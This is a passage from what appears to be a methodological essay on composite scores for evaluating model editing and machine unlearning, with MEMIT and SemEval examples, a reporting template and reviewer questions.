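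The minimum also uses averages over all records, so it cannot show whether the same edits succeeded on every measure. The anchors and formula here were chosen after the results were public, which norm 3 is meant to prevent. MEMIT's lead is too large for that to matter, but a close comparison would need a formula chosen in advance.

### Objections

Leaderboards need one number to sort by. They can sort by the anchored minimum and show its components, the controls and any failed gates in adjacent columns. However, no such number is free of value judgements. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds up how far a model's forget-set and retain-set accuracies are from those of a retrained model. The paper acknowledges that this total "is itself a utility choice", because it weights the two differences equally and ignores the model's internal representations. *Learning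 What to Forget* (2026) instead reports a panel of measures for forgetting, the robustness of that forgetting, and utility, because "no single score captures all three".

The threshold for a gate is arbitrary, and it can decide who wins a contest. In the 7B results that Ramakrishna and colleagues report for SemEval, all of the top five would still have qualified if the minimum had been 0.75 on the anchored scale (an MMLU accuracy of 0.433). At a minimum of 0.90 (an accuracy of 0.470), the winner's 0.443 would have been too low, and ZJUKLAB, with 0.471, would have won. Authors can publish the ranking at two or three thresholds, as some steering papers do for coherence, so that readers can use the one that fits their purpose.

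A gate also gives teams an incentive to stop just above it. Keeping preservation in the composite reduces that incentive. If the composite is an anchored minimum and the gate is 0.75, an entry that only just passes cannot score above about 0.75, however well it forgets. Hidden test data, as in SemEval, also helps, because a team cannot know exactly how its model will score. However, the SemEval organisers accepted up to five versions from each team and counted the best valid one, so a team could risk some versions falling below the gate.

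A minimum is noisier than a mean and biased downwards when several components are close. If ten anchored components all have a true value of 0.70 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest will average 0.67. With two components, it will average 0.69. Anchoring adds to the noise because dividing by a range of 33.5 points instead of 100 makes an error three times as large. Large test sets keep both effects small, and resampling shows how large they are. A benchmark with many similar preservation tests should average them within groups first, so that it takes the minimum over three or four components rather than thirty.

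The minimum also stays the same when any component other than the weakest improves. A method with anchored scores of 0.7 and 0.7 ties with one that has 0.7 and 1.0, although most people would prefer the second. The harmonic mean separates them, at 0.70 and 0.82, and is a reasonable alternative once the components have sound anchors. For the four editors above, the harmonic mean is 0.84 for MEMIT and less than 0.02 for the other three. The minimum is the safer default because readers can interpret it without knowing the other components. A minimum of 0.71 means that every component is at least 0.71.

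Retain-only models are too costly for large language models, since training one means repeating the original training without the forget set. Several cheaper references answer part of the question:

- If the researchers added the forget set by fine-tuning, they can fine-tune the original model on the retain set alone.
- If the test consists of multiple-choice questions on a topic the model should know nothing about, the chance level can serve as the ideal.
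- If the forget set consists of real facts, matched questions about invented people or events can show how often a model answers correctly when it cannot know the answer.
- A retain-only version of a smaller model can show whether a measure separates the two kinds of model at all.

None of these fully replaces a retain-only model for privacy tests, because those tests depend on how confident a model of the same size would be about text it never saw. A paper without that reference should report its privacy results as changes from the unmodified model, not as closeness to the ideal. A retain-only model is also just one of many that different training runs could have produced. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* measures distance from one retrained model with one seed, so some of that distance may reflect chance differences between retrained models.

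### When a composite is acceptable

A composite is useful for choosing among hundreds of settings or sorting a long table, where nobody could weigh every component by hand. It is safe to use when:

- the do-nothing control and the wrecked model both score near 0, and the paper prints those scores
- the authors chose the formula before seeing the results
- every component appears beside the composite
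- the main ranking survives a change from one reasonable formula to another, or the authors say where it changes

A composite score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a modified model, because that decision depends on particular harms, each of which needs its own limit. Comparing composites across datasets or models also requires checking the anchors.

### A template for authors

The first two columns are a one-page form. The third fills it in for MEMIT's 10,000 edits to GPT-J, using Meng and colleagues' published results and the anchors above.

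| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Model, method, number and order of changes | GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch |
| Unmodified model | Raw score on every component | Efficacy 15.2, generalization 17.7, preservation 83.5 |
| Wrecked model | How the authors made it, and its raw scores | None; preservation anchor assumed to be chance, 50 |
| Random intervention | How the authors matched its size, and its raw scores | None |
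| Reference for a good result | Retain-only or prompted model | None; a prompt that states the new fact would serve |
| Formula | Anchors, weights, order of averaging, treatment of zeros | Minimum of three anchored scores, each averaged over all records; zeros kept |
| Gates | Threshold, reason and date | None in advance; 95% of unedited entropy suggested afterwards |
| Components | Raw and anchored scores | 98.9, 88.6 and 73.7; anchored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.71 |
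| Composite | Score and interval | 0.71 (0.69 to 0.72) |
| Worst component | Name and score | Preservation, 0.71 |
| Worst cases | Type of case, with examples | Edits to the sport an athlete plays |
| Trade-off curve | Efficacy and preservation at each strength, including zero | Curve over the number of edits, from 1 to 10,000, but none over strength |
| Uncertainty | Intervals over cases and trained models, and what they omit | Over records only |
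| Damage outside the score | Known side effects and untested abilities | Entropy 619.9 against 622.4 unedited; general ability and later edits untested |

The gaps in the third column are not unusual for a paper from 2022, and an author could fill several of them with a few more evaluation runs. Writing "none" is better than leaving the row out, because readers can then see which failures the results do not rule out.

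### Five questions for reviewers

1. What would the unmodified model and a wrecked model score on this composite?
2. Which component is lowest, and does the claimed improvement hold on that component?
3. Did the authors fix the formula, gates and settings before seeing the test results, and did they choose the settings on separate data?
4. Is the lead larger than the variation between test cases and between trained models?
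5. What damage could this intervention do that none of the tests would detect?
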